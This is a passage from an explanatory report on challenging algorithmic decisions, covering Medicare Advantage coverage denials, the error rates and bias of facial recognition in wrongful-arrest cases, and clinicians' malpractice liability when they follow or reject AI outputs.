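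According to the newsletter, federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed refusals for skilled nursing care ended in approval, compared with 97% for requests that naviHealth handled. Both figures are alarming, but they are too close to show that the algorithm made refusals worse. The Minnesota court cites stronger evidence from a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That increase still does not show which refusals were wrong, or separate the program's effect from that of other changes.

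An insurer may reverse a decision on appeal because the first reviewer misread the record or because the doctor sent new evidence. Insurers should record which happened, since a misreading is an error in their own process, while new evidence may indicate a problem with how they collect information.

An insurer or regulator could estimate the true error rate by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If they found 60 wrong refusals among 200, the error rate would be 30%, with a confidence interval from about 24% to 36%. For an insurer with 100,000 such refusals, that would mean at least 24,000 patients were wrongly refused cover.

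### California's SB 1120 and Medicare's rules

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Any AI tool an insurer uses in this process must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and must not rely solely on group data. Regulators can inspect the tool, and the insurer must periodically review its performance.

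The rule on group data in effect requires insurers to consider the third kind of evidence. A prediction based on six million other patients could inform a decision but could not settle it. The law sets no minimum time for the professional's review, so an auditor should check how long each review took and whether the professional opened the record.

SB 1120 would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. Employers that pay their staff's medical claims themselves are also largely exempt from state insurance law.

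Medicare has similar rules. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and a professional with relevant expertise has to review a refusal before the plan issues it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, said in guidance that year that a plan may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not end post-acute care on that prediction alone. Since January 2026, plans have also had to decide most requests for prior authorisation within seven days, or 72 hours if urgent, and give a specific reason for each refusal.

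In the same month, CMS began a pilot called WISeR in traditional Medicare, which has required prior authorisation for few services. In six states, technology companies use AI to help check requests for a short list of treatments, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. The provider can resubmit the request as often as it likes, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before payment. A formal appeal is possible only after treatment, once Medicare has refused the claim.

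CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. This gives them a reason to refuse doubtful requests, and patients whose providers do not resubmit after a refusal may never reach the stage where they can appeal. Evaluators should therefore judge the pilot partly by what happens to these patients.

### What a working appeal route needs

An appeal needs a reviewer who can reverse the decision and has no reason to avoid doing so. A nurse who faces discipline for departing from a prediction has such a reason, however well qualified she is. In *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis*, a study of software for police, Maoro and Geierhos (2025) cite Almada's warning that people who only confirm or correct automated decisions may stop thinking critically. He suggests making them choose between several options. An insurer could go further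 and have the reviewer read the medical record and write down how many days of care the patient needs before she sees the prediction.

An appeal has to be decided before the contested decision does harm. When a Medicare Advantage plan ends cover for skilled nursing care, it must normally give two days' notice. The patient can appeal to an independent organisation by noon on the day before cover ends, and the organisation must decide by the end of the day after it receives the records it needs. This is fast enough to be useful, but a confused 91-year-old with a broken leg has very little time to start an appeal. Continuing cover until the reviewer has decided would reduce the pressure on him.

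He or his representative also needs a record of the data the tool used, its prediction, the plan's specific reason, and the name and role of the person who decided. He should be able to correct the data and add new evidence, and the reviewer should have to respond to it. Henin and Le Métayer, whose work Maoro and Geierhos summarise, propose an exchange in which the challenger cites a rule or norm and the decision maker answers with evidence, until one side concedes. This would prevent an insurer from just repeating that the care was "not medically necessary".

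Finally, when an appeal succeeds, the insurer should also correct similar cases. If a reviewer finds that the tool ignored whether patients live alone, the insurer should search for other refusals with the same fault, including those that nobody appealed. Otherwise each patient has to discover and prove the same error again. The correction must also last, so the insurer must not be able to issue a new notice a week later based on the same prediction.

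### Grading an appeal route

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose a score between 0 and 1 for how contestable a system is. An assessor grades eight properties, divides each grade by its maximum and adds them up with these weights:

| Property | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 |
| Who can contest | 0.12 |
| Traceability | 0.12 |
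| Safeguards against retaliation or harm | 0.12 |
| Whether the system changes after challenges | 0.10 |
| Audits | 0.10 |
| Ease of contesting | 0.07 |
| Quality of explanations, as users rate it | 0.07 |

Moreira and colleagues apply their scoring method to an imagined chest X-ray system that shows heat maps. Clinicians can challenge its outputs, but patients have no appeal process and nobody tells them that they could object. The system scores 0.551. With changes the researchers consider highly feasible, such as a formal appeal process, the score rises only to 0.622. With a set of harder changes, including outside audits and wider access to the logs, it reaches 0.927.

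The list of properties is a useful checklist, especially the ten criteria for ease of contesting, which include fees, languages, help for the challenger and time limits. The weights are much harder to defend. Replacing the heat maps with a readable model would add 0.15 to the score, while opening the process to patients and meeting all ten criteria would together add only 0.116. If Freiesleben and colleagues are right that explanations rarely prove an error in the case at hand, explainability should not count for more than a working appeal.

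Moreira and colleagues' score also leaves out results, although their mathematical definition of contestability includes the lowest success rate of any group. A hospital or regulator could measure results directly by submitting test cases with known errors through the ordinary appeal route and recording how many are corrected, how long each case takes, and whether the people handling them find the other patients affected.

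## Challenging a biometric match

A biometric match is a software result indicating that two images or two fingerprints come from the same person. If the matched person can prove he was somewhere else, he can refute the match without examining the software. If he can't, a defence expert needs to find out how often such searches return the wrong person and what the police did to check the result before arresting him.

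### From an image to a match

A face recognition system works in four steps:

1. The software finds the face in the image, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes are in a standard position.
2. A neural network turns the face into a *template*, a list of several hundred numbers. Training has adjusted the network so that photographs of one person get similar templates and photographs of different people get different ones.
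3. The software calculates how similar two templates a and b are, often as the cosine of the angle between them: s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).
4. It declares a match if s is above the threshold.

An *identification search* compares an unknown face, the *probe image*, with every record in a database and returns a list of candidates. *Verification*, as at a passport gate, compares a face with only one record. Mistakes in a search can be more serious for an innocent person because, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out, a false match puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

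NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities of a match. Each algorithm has its own scale, and larger databases tend to produce higher scores for the wrong people because they contain more lookalikes. In a lawsuit over an arrest at a Reno casino, a former security guard testified that he had received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

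Most of this also applies to fingerprints. The software compares the positions of ridge endings and forks, scores the similarity and ranks the candidates. Complete prints taken under controlled conditions give very low error rates. Biometric Update's *Identy joins NIST fingerprint biometrics performance evaluation with strong results* reports that, in NIST's test of prints of the kind taken at borders, Identy's software missed one person in 10,000 at a threshold where one search in 1,000 wrongly returned someone. Smudged, partial prints from crime scenes are much harder to match. In 2004, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, after a database search and several examiners had linked him to a print from the Madrid train bombings. Spanish police later matched the print to another man.

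### Two illustrative calculations

Suppose a system has a false match rate of one in a million, and police search a database of a million people that does not include the culprit. The expected number of false matches is:

1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1

The chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

NIST uses this model for algorithms that compare the probe image with each record separately. A significant minority of algorithms work differently, so testers have to measure their error rates in real searches.

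A match from such a search means little unless the culprit is likely to be in the database. Suppose police run 100 searches, and the culprit is in the database for 10 of them and always ranks first in the results. Those 10 searches return the right person, but about 57 of the other 90 return someone innocent. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted only 81 leads from 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, possibly because the culprit was often missing from the database or the image was too poor.

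The second example is a street camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people walk past. The system recognises 90% of those on the watchlist and gives a false alert for one in 10,000 of the others:

| People on the watchlist who pass | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

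The camera is equally accurate in every row, but as with sepsis alerts, a smaller share of its alerts are correct when real cases are rarer.

London's Metropolitan Police reports much better figures. According to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct at a threshold of 0.6. The false alert rate was 0.0003%, about 33 times lower than in the example. At that rate, even if only one wanted person passed a camera, about 75% of its alerts would be correct.

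Wanted people may also be more common in the places the police choose. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests from more than 470,000 people who passed cameras in Croydon, or about 37 per 100,000. The police's figures therefore do not show that a similar camera would do as well in an ordinary street, or with a much longer watchlist.

### Current error rates

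According to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST measures false matches by comparing high-quality frontal portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. To measure missed matches, it compares medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks with good portraits, at a stricter threshold that gives 1 false match in 100,000.

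Missed matches and false matches have different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, for example, or the camera may be at the wrong height for a very tall person. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, which can happen if the training images included too few people from a group. A better camera therefore won't necessarily protect an innocent person from a false match.

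In a 2019 NIST study, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. If the million people in the first example all belonged to a group with a rate ten times higher, the search would give ten false matches on average instead of one.

Algorithms have improved since then. At strict thresholds, the best ones in NIST's tests now miss fewer than 1% of matches between good portraits of the same person. Grother, who works on NIST's evaluations, describes broad and lasting gains but says the continued use of old algorithms is a risk.

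UK police were searching the Police National Database with an old version of Cognitec's facial recognition software. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested that version, 5.5, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that the current version was 5.9.

The NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police custody images. The probe images included selfies and outdoor photographs, but the faces were large, in focus and mostly well posed. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The next table shows the results with a threshold. The last four columns give the share of searches that returned somebody even though the person in the probe image was not in the database.

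| Threshold | Right person returned | All | White people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate averaged 2.7%, but it was almost 10% for Black women, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.4% for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then found 86.9% of Black people who were in the database, compared with 91.3% of white people and 97.9% of Asian people.

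The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the setting police used returned the right person in over 99% of searches. In the NPL's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

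These figures probably understate false matches in real searches. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, over 100 times as many as the test database. If NIST's model applies, the 0.2% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to roughly 19%. Blurred images from security cameras could also shift the scores. Even the false positive rate of zero at 0.90 is uncertain, because the NPL tested only 401 people.

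The Home Office has since bought an algorithm from Idemia. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the NPL tested it at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981, and in every demographic group it found everyone who was in the database and returned no matches for people who were not. An expert needs the test results for the algorithm and version that the police used on the day, because a good result for Idemia's algorithm doesn't show that a match made by Cognitec's software is reliable.

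### Heat maps for pairs of faces

A heat map for face comparison shows which parts of two images made their templates similar. The simplest way to make one is masking. *Found in Translation* (2025) masks named features such as the eyes and nose, and lists how much each contributed to the similarity score. In one example, the map marks the eyes as different and the rest of the face as similar. An examiner can use the map as a suggestion about where to look.

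Researchers test these maps with the deletion and insertion tests used for medical images. *Explainable Face Recognition via Improved Localization* (2025) removed the 20% of the image that its map ranked highest, and the model's confidence fell by 62%. Removing areas chosen by a random map lowered it by 42%, so about two thirds of the drop would have occurred without a useful map. *FAME* (2026) reports better insertion scores than rival methods in most of its tests, and comparable or better deletion scores.

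The choice of method still matters. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) found that xFace, one of the strongest masking methods, needs 2,260 runs of the network for each map and sometimes does no better than chance. That comparison used only pairs of images of the same person, so it did not test how maps behave when the match is wrong, which a defendant needs to know.

Even a perfectly faithful map would not solve this problem, because it shows what produced the score, not whether the two images show the same person. If the system wrongly matches two brothers because their eyes are similar, the map will correctly highlight their eyes. A map can help the defence more if it highlights a hood, glasses or a patch of background. The expert can then remove that feature from the probe image and see whether the score falls.

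### How examiners compare faces

A trained examiner first decides which features the probe image shows clearly enough to use. She should describe them before she sees the suspect's photograph, so that his face does not influence what she sees in a blurred image. She then compares features such as the ears, nose, hairline, scars and moles, and decides whether lighting, age or camera angle could explain each difference. A second examiner should repeat the work without knowing her conclusion.

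One difference that nothing can explain is enough to exclude a suspect, however many features agree. Agreement is harder to interpret, because many people share the same features. Examiners can express its strength as a *likelihood ratio*:

LR = P(these similarities and differences | same person) / P(these similarities and differences | different people)

Odds that it is the suspect = odds before the comparison × LR

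Suppose an examiner reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If any of 100,000 people could have committed the crime, the chance that it was the suspect is only about 1%. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to ten people, the chance is about 99%. A court that hears only "1,000 times more likely" could easily give the same weight to both cases.

A database search selects a suspect because he looks like the culprit, so the examiner should expect a strong resemblance even if he is innocent. She should compare the resemblance with that of the best lookalike in a million people, not a random stranger. An algorithm's score and an examiner's opinion of the same two photographs are not independent evidence. There is little reliable data on how common facial features are, so the expert should ask whether a reported ratio came from measurements or judgment.

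Studies show that training affects how often people make mistakes when they review face matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), people reviewing candidate lists from a passport database made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system at work did no better than students, but specially trained examiners did 20 percentage points better.

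In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues gave several groups 20 difficult pairs of photographs. Forensic examiners had a median AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.68 for students and 0.96 for the best algorithm. The examiners had up to three months and could use their own tools, so the result does not show how well an officer would do in a few minutes.

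The Home Office treats results from the Police National Database as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and an investigating officer must each look at a potential match, and investigators must find other evidence before they act. The NPL did not test how well this review works. An expert should therefore ask for the reviewers' error rates, particularly on lists that do not contain the right person.

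### The arrest of Christopher Gatlin

On 7 December 2020, attackers beat a security guard at a railway station near St. Louis, Missouri, and left him with a brain injury. He repeatedly told police that he could not remember the men. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* describes what followed, based on the court record and a lawsuit later brought by Gatlin, who was arrested for the attack.

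1. **Probe image.** A detective took a still from surveillance video. It was grainy and blurred, taken from a distance and from above. A hood covered part of the man's forehead, and a medical mask covered part of his face.
2. **Search.** The regional system compared the still with more than 250,000 mugshots and returned several candidates. One was Gatlin, whom nothing else had linked to the attack. The system's manual warned that the probe image had to be of high quality.
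3. **Line-up.** In August 2021, police showed the victim six photographs, including Gatlin's. He leaned towards another man, then wavered. An officer encouraged him to consider features such as complexion and clothing, and he finally chose Gatlin.
4. **Arrest.** Police arrested Gatlin on 14 August 2021. He could not pay the $75,000 bond and spent about 17 months in jail.
5. **Collapse of the case.** His lawyer obtained the body camera recording of the line-up. In February 2024, a judge excluded the victim's identification because officers had departed from accepted procedure. The charges ended in March 2024.

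The recording that exposed the error existed before Gatlin's arrest, so a prosecutor who had watched it then would have had good reason not to charge him. The probe image could have stopped the case even earlier, because it did not meet the manual's requirement.

The line-up did not independently corroborate the match, although it appeared to. Police had chosen Gatlin's photograph because software had found that he resembled the attacker, so even a witness with a good memory might have picked him. Evidence that does not depend on his face, such as phone location data or a shift record, would have been an independent check.

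### Court cases in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, a judge in Cleveland compared a facial recognition match to an anonymous tip. According to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*, police had used the software to search for a man filmed six days after a murder, at a different place, and got eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. Even a correct match would only have identified the man in the video, not the killer. The police application for a search warrant did not mention the software or the other people in its results. The judge threw out the evidence, and prosecutors appealed.

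Porcha Woodruff lost her case against a Detroit officer in August 2025. Police had arrested her for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, after a face search and a photo line-up in which the victim picked her. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that the judge found the arrest troubling but held that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Detroit police no longer make arrests based on line-ups that come from a face search. That rule addresses the weakness in Gatlin's case better than the court's decision did.

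In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a detective proceed. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* sets out his claims. The detective used face recognition software to search for a man who had tried to cash a suspect cheque, and it returned Osorio's mugshot and a Facebook profile in another name. The detective wrote that he had found the mugshot with "investigative tools", without mentioning face recognition. Osorio spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he had been at work in Nebraska.

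The judge held that the US Constitution does not allow an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also denied the detective immunity at this stage. The ruling assumes Osorio's account is true and does not settle what happened. It helps people arrested on a match alone, but Woodruff's case shows that a court may require little extra evidence.

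Angela Lipps sued the city of Fargo, North Dakota, in September 2026 after nearly six months in jail. She alleges that police relied only on a match from Clearview AI, whose database consists of photographs from the internet. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo had seen the same match and declined to seek charges. Lipps says she has a neck tattoo that the woman in the footage lacked. If she had the tattoo when the footage was recorded, and the footage clearly shows that part of the woman's neck, an examiner could have excluded her.

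The probe image in her case came from a fake identity card. If a thief had put someone else's photograph on the card, even a correct match would have led police to another victim.

### EU rules

Article 14(5) of the AI Act will bar deployers from acting on a match from a *remote biometric identification* system, which identifies people at a distance, unless at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. An officer who only countersigns a colleague's conclusion probably does not count. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The rule applies from December 2027, along with the other duties for biometric systems.

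The Act already limits live identification by police in public places. Since February 2025, they have been able to use it only for three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

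National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it in advance except in emergencies. Police may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output. The Act also bans systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security camera footage.

Searches of recorded images fall under less strict rules, which also start in December 2027. Police will generally need approval within 48 hours, but not when they first identify a suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime. They must record each use in the police file, which the defence can request. Article 86 may also entitle the matched person to an explanation.

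The EU's Law Enforcement Directive already forbids police to process biometric data to identify someone unless it is strictly necessary. It also forbids solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. Police must log who consulted or disclosed data, when, and why. They can restrict a suspect's access to his data to protect an investigation, but he can ask the data protection authority to check on his behalf.

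### UK rules

In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the police force's use of live face recognition was unlawful. The force's policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, brought a similar challenge against the Metropolitan Police and lost in April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the force's 2024 policy sets clear enough limits on where it uses cameras and whom it looks for. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty, so the judgment does not decide those questions. Thompson and Carlo plan to appeal.

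The judgment does not mean that the match in Thompson's case was right. In February 2024, a camera near London Bridge matched him to an image of his brother. Officers threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints, and he says his passport and bank cards did not convince them. Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment* says he later received a payment. Close relatives are a known difficulty for facial recognition. The NPL's volunteers included identical twins, and although the software never mistook one for the other, their similarity scores were in the range typical of two photographs of the same person.

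The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias in the Police National Database only in late November 2025, about a week before the public did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. A defence expert should not assume that a regulator has seen the test results.

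The government plans legislation specific to police biometrics. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, promises defined police powers and an independent oversight body that can enforce standards. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* adds that the body could pause deployments and that police would have to show evidence of independent testing for bias. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked what powers and money the body would have, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. Until Parliament passes a law, a challenge must rely on human rights, data protection and equality law, and the force's own policy.

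### What a defence expert should request

- The original probe image and the full video, with every cropped, sharpened or otherwise edited version.
- The name and version of the software, the threshold, and the maximum number of candidates.
- The complete candidate list with ranks and scores. If the next candidate scored almost as high as the defendant, the score hardly distinguishes them.
- Every other search in the case, including searches with other images or systems and those that returned nobody.
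- The size and source of the database, the defendant's image and its date, and whether any close relatives are in it.
- Independent test results for the same version and threshold, with similar images and people of the defendant's sex, age and ethnicity.
- Each reviewer's notes, training and test results, and what the reviewer knew about the score, the case and other people's conclusions.
- Recordings of any line-up, the reason for including the defendant's photograph, and the witness's first words.
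- The application for the arrest or search warrant, to check whether police told the judge about the search and the other candidates.
- All evidence for and against the match that does not depend on the face, such as phone location, work records, payments and fingerprints, and a list of what police did not check.
- The access logs, and a chance to run the search again on the same version, once with the original database and once without the defendant's image.

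## Recording the decision and answering for it

If anyone has to answer for the harm caused by a wrong diagnosis, it is usually the clinician who followed or rejected the model's output. Courts judge negligence by what she could have known at the time, so her best evidence is a note she wrote before anyone knew whether the output was right.

### Four situations under negligence law

In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The standard is what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. In the US, a lay jury usually hears experts hired by each side and decides whether the doctor met that standard. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

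| | The output was right | The output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She followed it | Normally no injury to sue over | Would a careful clinician have seen reasons to reject it? |
| She rejected it | Were her reasons sound on the evidence she had? Would following it have prevented the injury? | Normally no injury, unless the disagreement delayed treatment |

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote a legal argument that following a wrong output breaches the standard of care only if the reasons to depart from that output were sufficiently obvious to a professional. Suppose the radiologist accepts the 0.81 score and the patient has a severe reaction to the antibiotics. The radiologist had an obvious reason to doubt the output if an earlier film in the archive shows the same scar, but her mistake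 is much easier to defend if no such film exists.

A clinician who rejected a correct output also faces being judged in hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality, lay jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse the specialist who missed it. Software may have already pointed it out when the clinician first read the image, and some institutions permanently keep AI findings on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

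All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that relying on AI without thinking critically could amount to negligence. One also worried about how a record of accepting or rejecting a recommendation might affect their liability.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, participants sided with the patient about 56% of the time if nobody mentioned AI, 50% if the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% if the AI had found it. With roughly 260 people in each group, the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance, but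 the rise to nearly 75% could not.

An AI's *false omission rate* is the share of its negative outputs that are wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants this rate reduced support for the patient from half to a third. The researchers report that telling jurors the error rates also made them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted the AI. A hospital that has tested its software locally can give a court these figures.

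The same research group then varied how the radiologist worked in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's output, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

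The radiologist was equally wrong both times, so the jurors were rewarding the way she worked. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single read may look like passive deference to the AI, although this radiologist had contradicted it. Reading first without the AI's output takes some extra time, but it gives a hospital a legal advantage and a clearer record. According to AJMC (2026), it is still unknown whether a double read reduces liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

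Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated an experiment that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had run with 2,000 US adults. The new participants were 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, whose profession supplies the experts in German courts. Participants read a version of a story in which a doctor consulted the hospital's AI before choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, who was harmed in every version. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

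| Dose the doctor gave | What the AI had advised | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The journal prints 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

Among US adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. German physicians rated a non-standard dose 0.76 points higher if the AI had recommended it. The doctor who rejected standard advice and gave a non-standard dose got the lowest rating in all three groups, so a doctor in that position needs to write the most thorough note.

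These ratings cover one cancer case, and every average was above the midpoint of 4, so they do not predict verdicts. But they suggest that a doctor takes no extra legal risk by following unusual AI advice instead of rejecting it. In the radiology experiments, by contrast, rejecting the AI's finding clearly increased legal risk. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this encourages radiologists to go along with the AI, causing unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

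Jurors may also blame the software itself, which cannot pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 US participants divided the fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as a loss of data. A third assigned some of the fault to the AI. When told that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, participants often assigned that share to the victim and the user. If jurors in a medical case did the same, some of the software's share would fall on the patient and the clinician.

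### Whether a clinician needs an explanation

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

Supporters argue that a clinician who answers for a decision must be able to justify it. If an output contradicts her diagnosis and comes without reasons, she has nothing to weigh against her own reasons. She would also struggle in court, because if she says the output seemed reasonable, the patient's lawyer can reply that the injury proves it was not. German trainees in general practice, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, likewise did not accept "The LLM said so" as a justification for a clinical decision.

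Opponents reply that medicine has never required this. Doctors prescribe lithium and paracetamol because trials and experience show that they work, although nobody fully understands how. Patients consent to them after hearing about risks and benefits, not mechanisms. On this view, validated accuracy is enough, and choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain would harm patients.

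The comparison with drugs has two weaknesses. First, a drug's effects usually carry over from a trial to other hospitals, but a model's accuracy may not. One eye-screening model outperformed specialists during development, but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Second, a doctor who prescribes lithium knows her reasons for choosing it, including whether the trials covered patients like hers.

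Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also compare her patient with the people in a model's training data, which requires good documentation but no explanation of the output. They prefer to compare AI with clinical guidelines, where about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors consult guidelines but are not bound by them. However, unlike a bare score, a guideline usually comes with reasons and the strength of its evidence, so a doctor can see why it may not fit her patient.

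Their reply to the argument from responsibility is stronger. If the clinician has other evidence about the patient, she can weigh the model's output against it and justify her decision using all the evidence. If she has none, she cannot judge whether an explanation of the output is sound, so she depends on the model's track record whether or not she is given an explanation.

They also argue that requiring explainability can never improve the best achievable performance, because it only narrows the choice of models. This is true, but the requirement may not reduce performance either, as Rudin argues for patient records. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments rule out opaque systems that decide alone, but not those that a clinician consults.

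That conclusion seems right for negligence, because a clinician justifies her decision with facts about the patient, such as an old scar on an earlier film. She doesn't need a heat map to do this, and a heat map would not excuse her for ignoring the earlier film. But she has no good reason to act on an output that has neither usable test results nor evidence about the patient to support it.

### Disagreement as a reason to look again

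In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) reject three common rules as general policies for resolving a disagreement, though each can suit some cases. Under these rules, the clinician defers to the AI, overrules it, or asks a second doctor. Deferring ignores what only the clinician can observe. Overruling can discard a good output, and guidelines that allow it rarely specify when it is appropriate. A second opinion takes time and may add a third view.

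In a hypothetical case, a 75-year-old man has a small clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. His doctor prefers to monitor him without drugs, because he is stable and afraid of bleeding. The doctor and the AI may be using different evidence, since she has examined him and talked to him. They may also agree on the evidence but weigh the risks differently, or differ on how much it matters to avoid a clot or a bleed. Once she knows why they disagree, she can repeat a test, look for new evidence, consult a specialist or change the plan. Here, she might settle on a short course of blood thinners.

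A compromise is not always possible or safe. In the brain bleed case, the patient either receives the clot-dissolving drug or does not, and the decision cannot wait long. The best response to a disagreement there is to look again immediately at the spot the software marked.

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* shows why this is worthwhile. The AI found all 12 brain bleeds that the radiologists missed, but it missed 45 others, all of which the radiologists found. It also raised false alarms on 12.65% of scans without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists.

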